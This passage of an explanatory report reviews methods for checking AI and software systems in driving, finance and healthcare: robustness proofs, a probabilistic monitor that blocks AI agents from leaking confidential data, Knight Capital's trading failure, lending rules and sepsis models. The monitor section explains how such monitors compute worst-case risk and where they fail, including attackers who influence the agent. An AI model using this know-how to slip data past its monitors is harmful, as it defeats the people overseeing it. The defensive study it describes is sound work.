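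The driving experiment used 3,143 frames of 240 by 320 pixels from 22 dashcam videos, and two networks with six layers each. The networks were right on 97.2% and 96.3% of test frames. Proofs took about 0.09 seconds per frame.

| Largest change to any pixel | Test frames proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital photo is about 0.004. The method therefore proved nothing for changes of a quarter of a step, which are far too small to see. The failures may come from loose bounds, so they don't show that the networks would break the rule. But a passing cloud changes a picture much more than any of the changes in the table. The method can handle larger pictures and networks than earlier verifiers could, but it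 doesn't yet give drivers more protection.

As with reference networks, the rule concerns the networks' own outputs, so it is satisfied even if the detector confidently misses a red light and the other network accelerates.

Multiplying 0.4 by 0.2 also assumes that red lights and stopped cars are independent, but cars in front often stop because the light is red. Without an assumption about how the events are related, the probability in the first example could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9.

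### Two messages and one threshold

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates such ranges for AI agents that handle private data. In one example, company policy forbids an agent to send anything outside the company that depends on a confidential message. The agent is about to use two messages in a request to an external service. A classifier gives the first a 45% probability of being confidential and the second 25%.

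A simple monitor applies a threshold of 50% to each message, treats both as harmless and allows the request. But the policy is broken if either message is confidential, and

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 0.45 + 0.25 - P(\text{both})$$

If the two are independent, the probability that both are confidential is $0.45 \times 0.25 = 0.1125$, and the risk is 58.75%. If they are never both confidential, the risk rises to 70%. A monitor that applied the 50% threshold to the request as a whole would block it in either case.

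If the second message is confidential only when the first one is, the risk is 45%, and the monitor could allow the request. Messages about the same project are probably correlated in this direction, so the true risk may well lie between 45% and 58.75%, which could be above or below the threshold. Without information about how the messages are related, the monitor has to use 70% to be safe, so it will sometimes block harmless requests.

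When a rule is broken only if two things go wrong together, the risk is higher if those failures are positively correlated, as they were for the lender's two checks that both missed forged payslips. Suppose a tool for removing private details fails 10% of the time, and an agent runs it twice on the same file. A name the tool missed on the first run will still be there after the second, so the chance of two failures stays at 10%.

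### From measured errors to a worst case

Solko-Breslin and colleagues start by testing each tool on labelled cases. If the redaction tool fails on $k$ of $N$ files, the observed rate $k/N$ may be too low by luck. They therefore use a Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test. For 95% confidence, it is the rate $u$ that solves

$$P(k \text{ or fewer failures in } N \text{ cases} \mid \text{failure rate } u) = 0.05$$

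Five failures in 100 files and 50 in 1,000 both give an observed rate of 5%, but the upper bound is 10.2% for the smaller sample and 6.3% for the larger one. With no failures in $N$ files, the upper bound is roughly $3/N$. The calculation requires independent test cases that represent the files the tool will handle. For classifiers that score each file, the scores must also be calibrated.

The monitor then needs rules for how private data moves between files. Suppose an agent redacts a contract to make a draft, combines the draft with some notes into a report, and is about to email the report to an outside company. In Datalog, the relevant rules are:

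```
sensitive(draft)  :- sensitive(contract), redaction_failed.
sensitive(report) :- sensitive(draft).
sensitive(report) :- sensitive(notes).
```

The paper's figures are a 90% chance that the contract is sensitive, a 20% chance that the notes are, and a 10% chance that redaction fails. Probabilistic Datalog attaches probabilities to facts, and most versions assume the facts are independent. Under that assumption, the probability that the draft is sensitive is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the probability that the report is sensitive is $0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272$.

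To find the worst case, a program considers all eight combinations of the three facts. It gives each combination a probability so that the totals match the known figures, and makes the combinations with a sensitive report as probable as possible. One solution is:

| Contract sensitive | Redaction fails | Notes sensitive | Probability | Report sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 10% | Yes |
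| Yes | No | Yes | 20% | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 60% | No |
| No | No | No | 10% | No |

The worst-case risk is 30%. If the company blocks any email with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that uses the worst case will block this one, but a monitor that assumes independence will allow it to be sent.

With 20 facts there are over a million combinations, too many for a monitor that must keep up with an agent. The monitor therefore tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Every real distribution satisfies the conditions on these pairs, but so do some sets of numbers that match no real distribution, so the calculated maximum can be too high but never too low. If there is reason to treat two facts as independent or positively related, adding that as a condition gives a tighter bound.

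### What the benchmark tests measured

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested this on 197 sequences of computer commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from the ATBench benchmark. They counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold of 20%, 50% or 80%. The table gives the range of results across the three thresholds. Praline is an earlier program that also bounds the worst case.

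| Method | Unsafe actions blocked, Intercode | Unsafe actions blocked, ATBench | Share of blocks that were correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 100% | 98–100% | 0.2–0.3 s |
| Praline | 100% | 100% | 97–100% | 1–7 s |
| Sampling that assumes independence | 60–70% | 79–92% | 100% | Not reported |
| Separate threshold for each fact | 70–94% | 84–97% | 95–100% | Not reported |

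The 100% in the first row is mathematically guaranteed, because a method that never underestimates the worst case can't miss an action whose worst case is over the threshold. The useful findings are that it rarely blocked other actions and that it was fast. On six larger security-analysis tasks it was also fully accurate, but slower than Praline, averaging 1.9 seconds to Praline's 0.3.

These tests don't show how many real leaks the method would prevent. The researchers generated the detectors' probabilities at random and added their own data-sharing step to the Intercode sequences. They also left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact answer took too long to compute.

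The table also overstates the harm of assuming independence, because the sampling method picked a random value within each uncertain probability's range, while the worst case uses the top of the range. When given the top values on Intercode, the sampling method blocked 83–96% of unsafe actions instead of 60–70%.

Assuming independence can also lead to too many blocks. In another test, the researchers specified that all the input files were positively related. At a 20% threshold, 61% of the sampling method's blocks were correct, compared with 98% for the new method, which could use this information.

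Assuming the worst case becomes less useful as an agent's task gets longer. If an agent combines 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 63% if the risks are independent and 100% in the worst case. A monitor that assumes the worst case would block every such task. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 100% in long tasks even when each risk is tiny. Someone also has to write a rule for how each tool moves data, which is hardly possible when an agent writes its own programs as it works.

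### If someone wants the detector to fail

The researchers assume that an attacker may influence the agent and may know the policy and the tools' failure rates, but can't change those rates. They suggest that this assumption could be justified if the detectors receive only data from trusted sources, or if they are robust enough that an attacker's changes make no difference. The researchers don't test either approach.

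This is a large assumption for a security tool. A failure rate measured on ordinary files doesn't predict the rate on files an outsider has chosen, as in the case of the broker who exploited a flaw in the lender's model, so the worst-case calculation could start from the wrong error rate. The calculation allows for any relation between errors, but only if each error rate is right. The bound is therefore most convincing for accidental leaks, such as an agent attaching the wrong version of a contract.

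### What a combined guarantee has to state

Suppose the lender checks the 40% limit using one model that reads incomes from payslips and another that reads debts from bank statements. Staff check 1,000 random payslips from the files that the loan model proposed to approve in March, and find that the first model misread five. They find five errors in 1,000 bank statements as well. To be 95% confident in both bounds, the lender calculates an upper bound on each model's error rate at 97.5% confidence, which is 1.16%. The chance that at least one reading is wrong is no more than the sum of the two bounds, or about 2.3%, however the errors are related.

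Since a forbidden loan passes only when a reading is wrong, the lender can claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 2.3% of proposed approvals in files like March's both break the limit and pass. The claim has four parts, and it would mislead if any of them were missing:

| Part | In this example | If the lender leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Payments of at most 40% of income, as written in the program | Readers may assume that the check covers the whole lending policy |
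| Error bound | 1.16% for each model, from 1,000 labelled cases each | Readers may take the observed 0.5% as the true rate |
| Population | Files proposed for approval in March | Readers may apply the figure to new kinds of document, or to skilled forgers |
| Dependence assumption | None, so the lender adds the two bounds | Readers can't tell whether the figure would survive errors that occur together |

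Assuming that the errors are independent makes almost no difference here, because the result would still be about 2.3%. The assumption matters much more if the lender has two models read the same payslip and blocks any file on which they disagree. A wrong income then passes only if both models misread it. With a bound of 1.16% for each model, the chance of this is below 0.014% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 1.16% if they fail on the same blurred photographs. If the lender tests both models on the same 1,000 labelled payslips and they are never wrong together, the 95% upper bound on the chance that both are wrong falls to 0.3%, with no assumption about how their errors are related.

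## Finance: trading limits, credit decisions and compliance

A stock order is easier to check than a photographed payslip because its price and quantity are already numbers in fixed fields. US law requires brokers to check those numbers before an order reaches the market, whether a person or a program produced it.

### Limits on stock orders

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders straight to a stock exchange or a similar trading venue. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires such a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop several kinds of order, shown here with invented examples:

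| Control | Order it should stop |
|---|---|
| Credit or capital limit | A customer with a $10 million limit has used $9.8 million and orders another $500,000 of shares |
| Price or size limit | A customer who usually buys 1,000 shares orders 1 million |
| Duplicate check | The same order arrives 50 times in a second |
| Legal check | A customer orders shares that it is not allowed to trade |

The credit limit applies to a running total, so the broker has to track all of the customer's orders. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of SEC staff, adds that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them. Otherwise a customer with a $10 million limit could order $9 million of shares on each of three exchanges.

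The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. It may use software from an exchange or another supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the customer, and only the broker may adjust the limits during the day. A customer's trading program therefore can't raise its own limit. The broker may hand some of the legal checks to another broker that is closer to the final customer, but remains responsible for them. The original broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

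The law leaves the choice of limits to the broker. According to the SEC's staff, choosing a dollar amount takes business judgement, and the broker should be able to explain its choice and keep checking that the amount is still appropriate. The check is exact, but the limit it applies comes from a statistical study of how customers usually trade. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, which supervises US brokers under the SEC, found firms that had set unreasonable limits and failed to document their justification for them.

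TD Securities (USA) agreed to pay $85,000 over weaknesses in such controls, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that the firm had set its price control at 5% for shares above $50, although the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3%, so an order to buy a $100 share at $104 could have passed. The firm's predecessor also didn't apply the control to orders that clients had amended electronically, which meant an order could change after passing the check. Traders could override some blocks, and the firm had no adequate system for reviewing overrides.

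### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. It lost over $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

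The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On the server the technician missed, that setting started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

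| Time on 1 August | Event |
|---|---|
| From about 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system starts sending emails to staff that mention the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, but they are not designed as alerts and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up in one account |
| While staff look for the cause | They remove the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which starts Power Peg on those servers too |
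| After about 45 minutes of faulty trading | Knight has made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders |

Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. Its losses came from these positions.

Knight did have rule checks, but they tested customers' orders before the router processed them. There was nothing wrong with the 212 orders at that point. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate checks on the orders leaving the router, such as a comparison with the orders that had entered it. For each customer order, such a check could have enforced

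$$\text{shares traded so far} + \text{shares in the next order} \le \text{shares the customer ordered}$$

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

Knight also lacked an automatic capital limit. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any program that could stop orders. If the $6.65 billion in positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. A limit for the whole firm would have been higher, but even one of $100 million would have stopped the trading within a minute.

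The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had taken place. It gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Even so, staff noticed the problem when the market opened. An automatic check between the router and the market would have helped more than faster detection or any other control. The SEC suggests that having a second person check the installation could also have prevented the event. That would have prevented this fault, but a check on outgoing orders would have worked against any fault that produced too many of them.

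Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible, but didn't consider broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. According to the SEC (2013), Knight later paid $12 million to settle charges over the August 2012 failure, in the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

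This was an ordinary software failure that involved no learned model, so the case doesn't show how often AI trading systems fail or how they fail. It does show that a limit on outgoing orders can work without anyone understanding the fault. Comparing shares ordered with shares traded would have given the same result if a neural network had sent the extra orders.

Such limits only stop errors that are visible in a single order or a running total. If a learned trading model makes 10,000 normal-sized trades a day and loses an average of $5 on each, it loses $50,000 a day without necessarily breaching any limit. The firm would find that problem by monitoring the model's results. Knight's case isn't enough to estimate how much money limits usually save, because blocked orders rarely become public. The Market Access Rule had been in force for a year when Knight failed, so the legal duty to have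 a control didn't ensure that the firm had it.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Brokers quickly learn the results of their orders, but consumer lenders may wait years to learn who repays and usually never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the reasons for the decision. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, has explained that these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

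On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), which dealt with these notices when a lender uses complex algorithms. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that it withdrew several pieces of guidance on the subject. Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal, because the withdrawals removed only explanations of that duty. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed Regulation B, but the changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the reasons for a refusal.

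When a lender refuses an applicant because of an explicit rule, such as the 40% limit, the rule check identifies the reason, and the lender can store the figures with the refusal letter.

Many refusals come from a score instead. Suppose the lender uses a simple scorecard in which everyone starts with 700 points and needs 620 for approval. One applicant loses points for three things:

| Factor | Points lost |
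|---|---|
| Payments at 35% of income | 20 |
| Two missed payments on earlier loans | 70 |
| Only eight months in her current job | 20 |

The applicant scores 590, and the lender refuses her. If the refusal letter gives only "short time in current job" as the reason, that reason is accurate, and the scorecard did count it. But it lowered her score by only 20 points, and she would still have been refused with 610. Her missed payments lowered it by 70 points, and without them she would have scored 660. A program that checks only whether each stated reason is true would pass the letter. A better program would compare the stated reasons with the points lost and detect that the letter omits the largest factor.

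More complex models don't always give each factor a separate number of points. A neural network might refuse applicants who have a new job and a history of missed payments, but approve those with only one of these factors. Removing either factor would reverse the decision, so a program that tests them one at a time would find each fully responsible. The program can prove that changing a given fact would change the decision, but not which fact the lender should call the reason.

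| What the lender wants to know about a stated reason | What a program can establish |
|---|---|
| Is it specific enough? | Whether it comes from a list that people have approved |
| Is it true of this applicant? | Whether it matches the facts on file, if those are accurate |
| Did the lender consider this factor? | Whether the rule or model used it as an input |
| Did it lead to the refusal? | An exact answer for rules and simple scorecards, and a partial one for complex models |
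| Does the letter describe the decision fairly? | Only whether it passes the tests above, and a person has to judge the rest |

An approved list of reasons can itself cause errors. The CFPB's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, which lenders may use if appropriate. If a model relied on a factor that isn't on the list, the nearest item may describe the decision wrongly and still pass the program's test.

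The stated reason can also be wrong when the decision is right, as with the network that swapped "income not verified" and "payments too high". To detect this, the lender needs a person to compare the stated reason with the original documents in a sample of files.

### US guidance on bank models

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced 2011 guidance on models. The new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance with its bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

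Much of the regulators' guidance to banks concerns statistical monitoring. "Outcomes analysis" means comparing a model's outputs with what happened. If the errors are large or persistently outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. "Ongoing monitoring" means checking whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Regulators also advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on each other or on the same data.

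The guidance lets banks choose methods that suit their models and available data. It offers no specific solution for loans whose outcomes are years away, or for applicants the bank refused. The guidance isn't binding, and the regulators state that they won't criticise a bank for not following it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

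The guidance has two exclusions that matter for systems that combine models with rules. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes without such theories behind them. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI model are still covered.

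Here is how this might apply to a bank that makes loans in the way the hypothetical lender does:

| Part of the system | Position under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Neural network that predicts default | Covered |
| Program that enforces the 40% limit | Probably excluded, depending on where the limit came from |
| Language model that reads payslips | Excluded |
| All three working together | Not addressed directly |

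The second row is uncertain because the exclusion depends on whether a theory underlies the rule's "design or use". If a manager picked 40% as a round number, the program seems to be outside the guidance. If analysts chose 40% from a study of past defaults, the rule's design is based on statistics, and the bank could reasonably treat the same program as part of a model.

The guidance counts the quality of a model's inputs as part of that model's risk, so the bank has a reason to examine the income figures that the language model reads from payslips if they feed the default predictor. If the figures feed only the 40% check, the guidance excludes both the component that produces them and the one that uses them. In either case, a misread income can let a forbidden loan through. A bank that organises its checks by component could therefore validate the default predictor thoroughly but leave the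 income figures used by its strictest rule untested.

The same footnote that excludes these systems advises banks to use their own risk management to decide on controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative AI. It supports removing a framework that fitted language models badly, but criticizes the regulators for putting nothing in its place. It warns especially about chains of agents, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input and nobody may be accountable for the result. The old guidance, by contrast, assigned each model an owner and an independent validator.

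The OCC announced in April that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. FINRA has given brokers slightly more specific advice. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reports that FINRA expects people to monitor the outputs of generative AI and thinks autonomous agents may need new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. Restricting access works like a hard limit, because an agent can't send an order without access to the order system.

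### Money laundering and fraud

The OCC's bulletin also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. Rules and learned detectors have different weaknesses in this work. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which is easy to check, but a criminal can avoid the report by depositing $9,500 on each of five days. A second rule could add up a week's deposits and flag the total of $47,500, but it would also flag a busy restaurant that legitimately deposits that amount every week. A learned detector can compare each customer with its own history and with similar businesses, but it can't determine where the money came from.

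A bank might therefore use rules to raise alerts and a model to rank them. Suppose the rules raise 1,000 alerts a month, of which 50 deserve a report to the authorities. If investigators read every alert, 5% of their investigations are useful. If the bank instead closes the 600 lowest-scoring alerts without reading them, and the remaining 400 contain 47 of the 50 cases, that share rises to almost 12% and investigators have 60% fewer alerts to read.

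The other three cases are among the alerts that nobody read, so the bank can't count them. It could investigate a random 100 of the 600 closed alerts, but the sample would have a 58% chance of containing none of the three. Finding none would also be compatible with as many as 16 missed cases. Fraud detection has the same problem when a model closes alerts and the victims don't complain. A bank that reports only the higher share of useful investigations leaves out the missed cases.

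### VERAFI: rules in an agent's prompt

Financial firms also use language models to answer questions about company accounts. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) describe a system that gives such a model a set of accounting rules. Both work for AWS, and they generated the rules with its Automated Reasoning checks, which translate written policies into logic.

The test used questions from two existing benchmarks about four companies: American Water Works, AMD, American Express and Boeing. The system searches the companies' official filings for 15 relevant passages, and a second model picks the best three. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 then answers the question, using a calculator, a Python tool and web search. In the full version, the agent's prompt also contains rules such as "free cash flow is equal to operating cash flow minus capital expenditures".

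| System | Answers judged factually correct |
|---|---|
| Search and language model | 33.3% |
| Same, with the best three passages selected | 52.4% |
| Agent with calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
| Same agent with accounting rules in its prompt | 94.7% |

The abstract highlights an 81% relative improvement, from 52.4% to 94.7%. Of that 42.3-point gain, 38 points came with the agent and its tools, and only 4.3 came with the rules. The agent's completeness score was 96.4% both with and without the rules.

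Even the 4.3-point gain is weak evidence. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but most of its scores are consistent with a test of 21 questions (52.4%, for example, is 11 out of 21). If there were 21 questions, the rules improved the result by about one answer, and a score of 90% would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. The two agent prompts also differ in style, not only in the rules. The prompt with the rules calls for a concise professional analysis, while the other calls for clearly shown calculations. Another Claude model judged the answers, so their style could account for part of the difference in scores.

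A rule can help by settling which definition to use. One of VERAFI's rules defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. Suppose a company earns $10 million in a year when its assets grow from $80 million to $120 million. Its return is 10% under that rule, but 8.3% if the agent divides by year-end assets. The rule makes answers more consistent, but it raises the score only if the benchmark uses the same definition.

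No solver tests the system's answers, although its full name includes the word "verified." Akinfaderin and Subramanian describe the rules as soft constraints that guide the agent while it writes. The agent can misapply or ignore them, just as a network trained with a penalty for broken rules can still break one. The printed prompt gives each rule only in English, without the logical formula.

Under its prompt, the agent must briefly note any calculation that doesn't follow the rules, but otherwise leave rule numbers and validation details out of its answer. If an answer mentions no discrepancy, a compliance officer can't tell from it which rules the agent applied or whether it checked the figures. A separate program could recalculate each ratio from the figures quoted in the answer and store the result. This would catch division errors, but not the use of net income from the wrong year.

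## Healthcare: diagnosis, dosing and clinical records

Statistical monitoring should work better in hospitals than in consumer credit, because hospitals usually learn outcomes much sooner than lenders do. For example, a hospital knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Dosing also suits rule checks, because a program can compare a dose with a numerical limit before the drug reaches the patient.

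### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model flagged 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), so about seven out of eight flagged patients didn't have sepsis.

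The model's AUROC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Other external tests gave values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse, and varied more, in external tests than in Epic's own figures.

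The results may have been poor because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order adds little.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For each system, they found the cutoff score that would flag 60% of sepsis cases before they began.

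| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version of the sepsis model did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and patients had sepsis in only 7–14% of the visits it flagged. Most of the new version's alerts are still false. A hospital can greatly reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours after the first, but Wong and colleagues found that the share of correct alerts stayed low.

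The AUROC doesn't show what share of alerts will be correct. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged visits had sepsis than in Oregon, where the disease was more than three times as common. The right threshold also varies by site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The threshold in a rule such as "alert the nurse above 37" therefore has to come from local statistics.

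The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the patients who developed sepsis. The model flagged 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Even labels that arrive quickly can mislead if the model influences them. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had worsened. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which makes it more likely that the alert is counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, which suggests that the new version didn't change this effect much. However, all four had already used the old version's alerts, which may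 have affected the earlier rates too. Patients with untreated sepsis aren't counted as cases, so the true sensitivity may be lower.

The new version typically flagged the cases it caught before the doctors' first sign of suspicion, by a margin that ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. That could be enough time to start treatment earlier, but the study wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

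### Whether changed inputs mean worse predictions

Studies of real clinical data have produced conflicting results on whether changes in a model's inputs reliably predict a loss of accuracy. If they do, a hospital could monitor those changes without waiting for outcomes.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A model labelled the X-rays for 14 conditions, and a drift test compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, but the model's AUROC hardly changed. This real change in the patients would have set off an alarm based on inputs but not one based on accuracy, because the model was, on average, as accurate as before.

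Some harm may not have shown up in the averages. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the overall measures moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. The drift test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The test also needed many images. With samples of 500, it never came close to detecting an increase in male patients, while with 4,000 it detected a 40% increase. A clinic that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

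Kore and colleagues suggest using drift to decide when to pay specialists to label new images, which seems sensible. They don't claim that drift shows a model is failing.

In a Toronto study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from seven hospitals to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. One hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests: BNP, which helps diagnose heart failure, and D-dimer, which helps rule out blood clots. The drift test detected both changes, and the model's predictions for patients with respiratory disease worsened, with AUROC falling by 0.12. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, the drift test did not detect the change.

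The two studies are compatible. The Toronto model used laboratory tests as inputs, so it lost information when doctors ordered fewer of them, whereas an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 still shows the lungs. Subasri and colleagues also chose changes they thought might be harmful, so their results don't show how often an ordinary drift alarm indicates a loss of accuracy.

Hospitals can guard against some data changes without a statistical test. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of over 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The largest change came when the hospital switched from one standard list of diagnosis codes, with about 13,000 entries, to its successor, with about 68,000. Models that predicted deaths did worse across the switch. A hospital knows the date of such a switch in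 advance, so a one-line rule could stop a model from running on codes that it wasn't trained on.

The newest of these studies covers systems in routine use. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. One predicted sepsis:

| Period | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
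| Before deployment | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| First six months | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Later | 0.75 | 0.69 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk, and a lower slope means that the model exaggerates them. In its first six months, the sepsis model still ranked patients almost as well as before, as measured by AUROC, but its risk figures became less reliable. A hospital that calls a doctor whenever the predicted risk passes 20% would then call one for the wrong number of patients. In a radiology model, the AUROC fell first, from 0.86 to 0.83 in six months, before there was clear evidence of a change in the slope. Monitoring only one of the two measures would therefore have delayed finding a problem in at least one system.

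Loss of calibration had little association with changes in patients' demographics. It was much more strongly associated with missing inputs and, in most of the systems, with late inputs. In the sepsis model, the missing values were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A hospital can count missing values immediately, while the sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days to arrive.

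This is promising, but each system has only about 20 monthly readings. If missing data steadily increase while calibration steadily declines, the two will be associated even if neither causes the other. Kopanitsa adjusted for time in the combined analysis and describes the results as associations, not causes. The systems are anonymous, so other researchers can't check them.

A rule can detect missing data for each patient. Like HAIMEDA's input gate, a program could withhold a sepsis score if the patient has no recent blood count. Epic's first-hour advice amounts to such a rule, and under it 10–30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems had no reliable score before sepsis began. Such a rule stops the hospital from relying on an unreliable score, but someone still has to examine the patient.

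### GPT-4 and an expert system on scan reports

Much clinical information is in free text, which rules handle badly. *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* (Prenosil et al., 2025) combined the language model GPT-4 with a rule-based expert system. GPT-4 extracted possible facts from each report, and the expert system checked them against medical rules and produced the final labels.

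The test used 206 consecutive reports of PET/CT scans from patients with prostate cancer. These scans show both the body's structure and where a tracer has collected. The system had to extract 26 items from each report, 5,356 in all. It also had to determine whether the patient qualified for a study, whether the cancer had returned, and the patient's level of PSA, a blood marker for the disease. Physicians provided the reference answers. Where answers differed, an adjudicator reviewed the case without knowing who or what had given each answer.

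| | Study inclusion (F1) | Recurrence (F1) | PSA values correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.63 | 0.95 | 96.6% |
| Physicians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 98.1% |
| GPT-4 with expert system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

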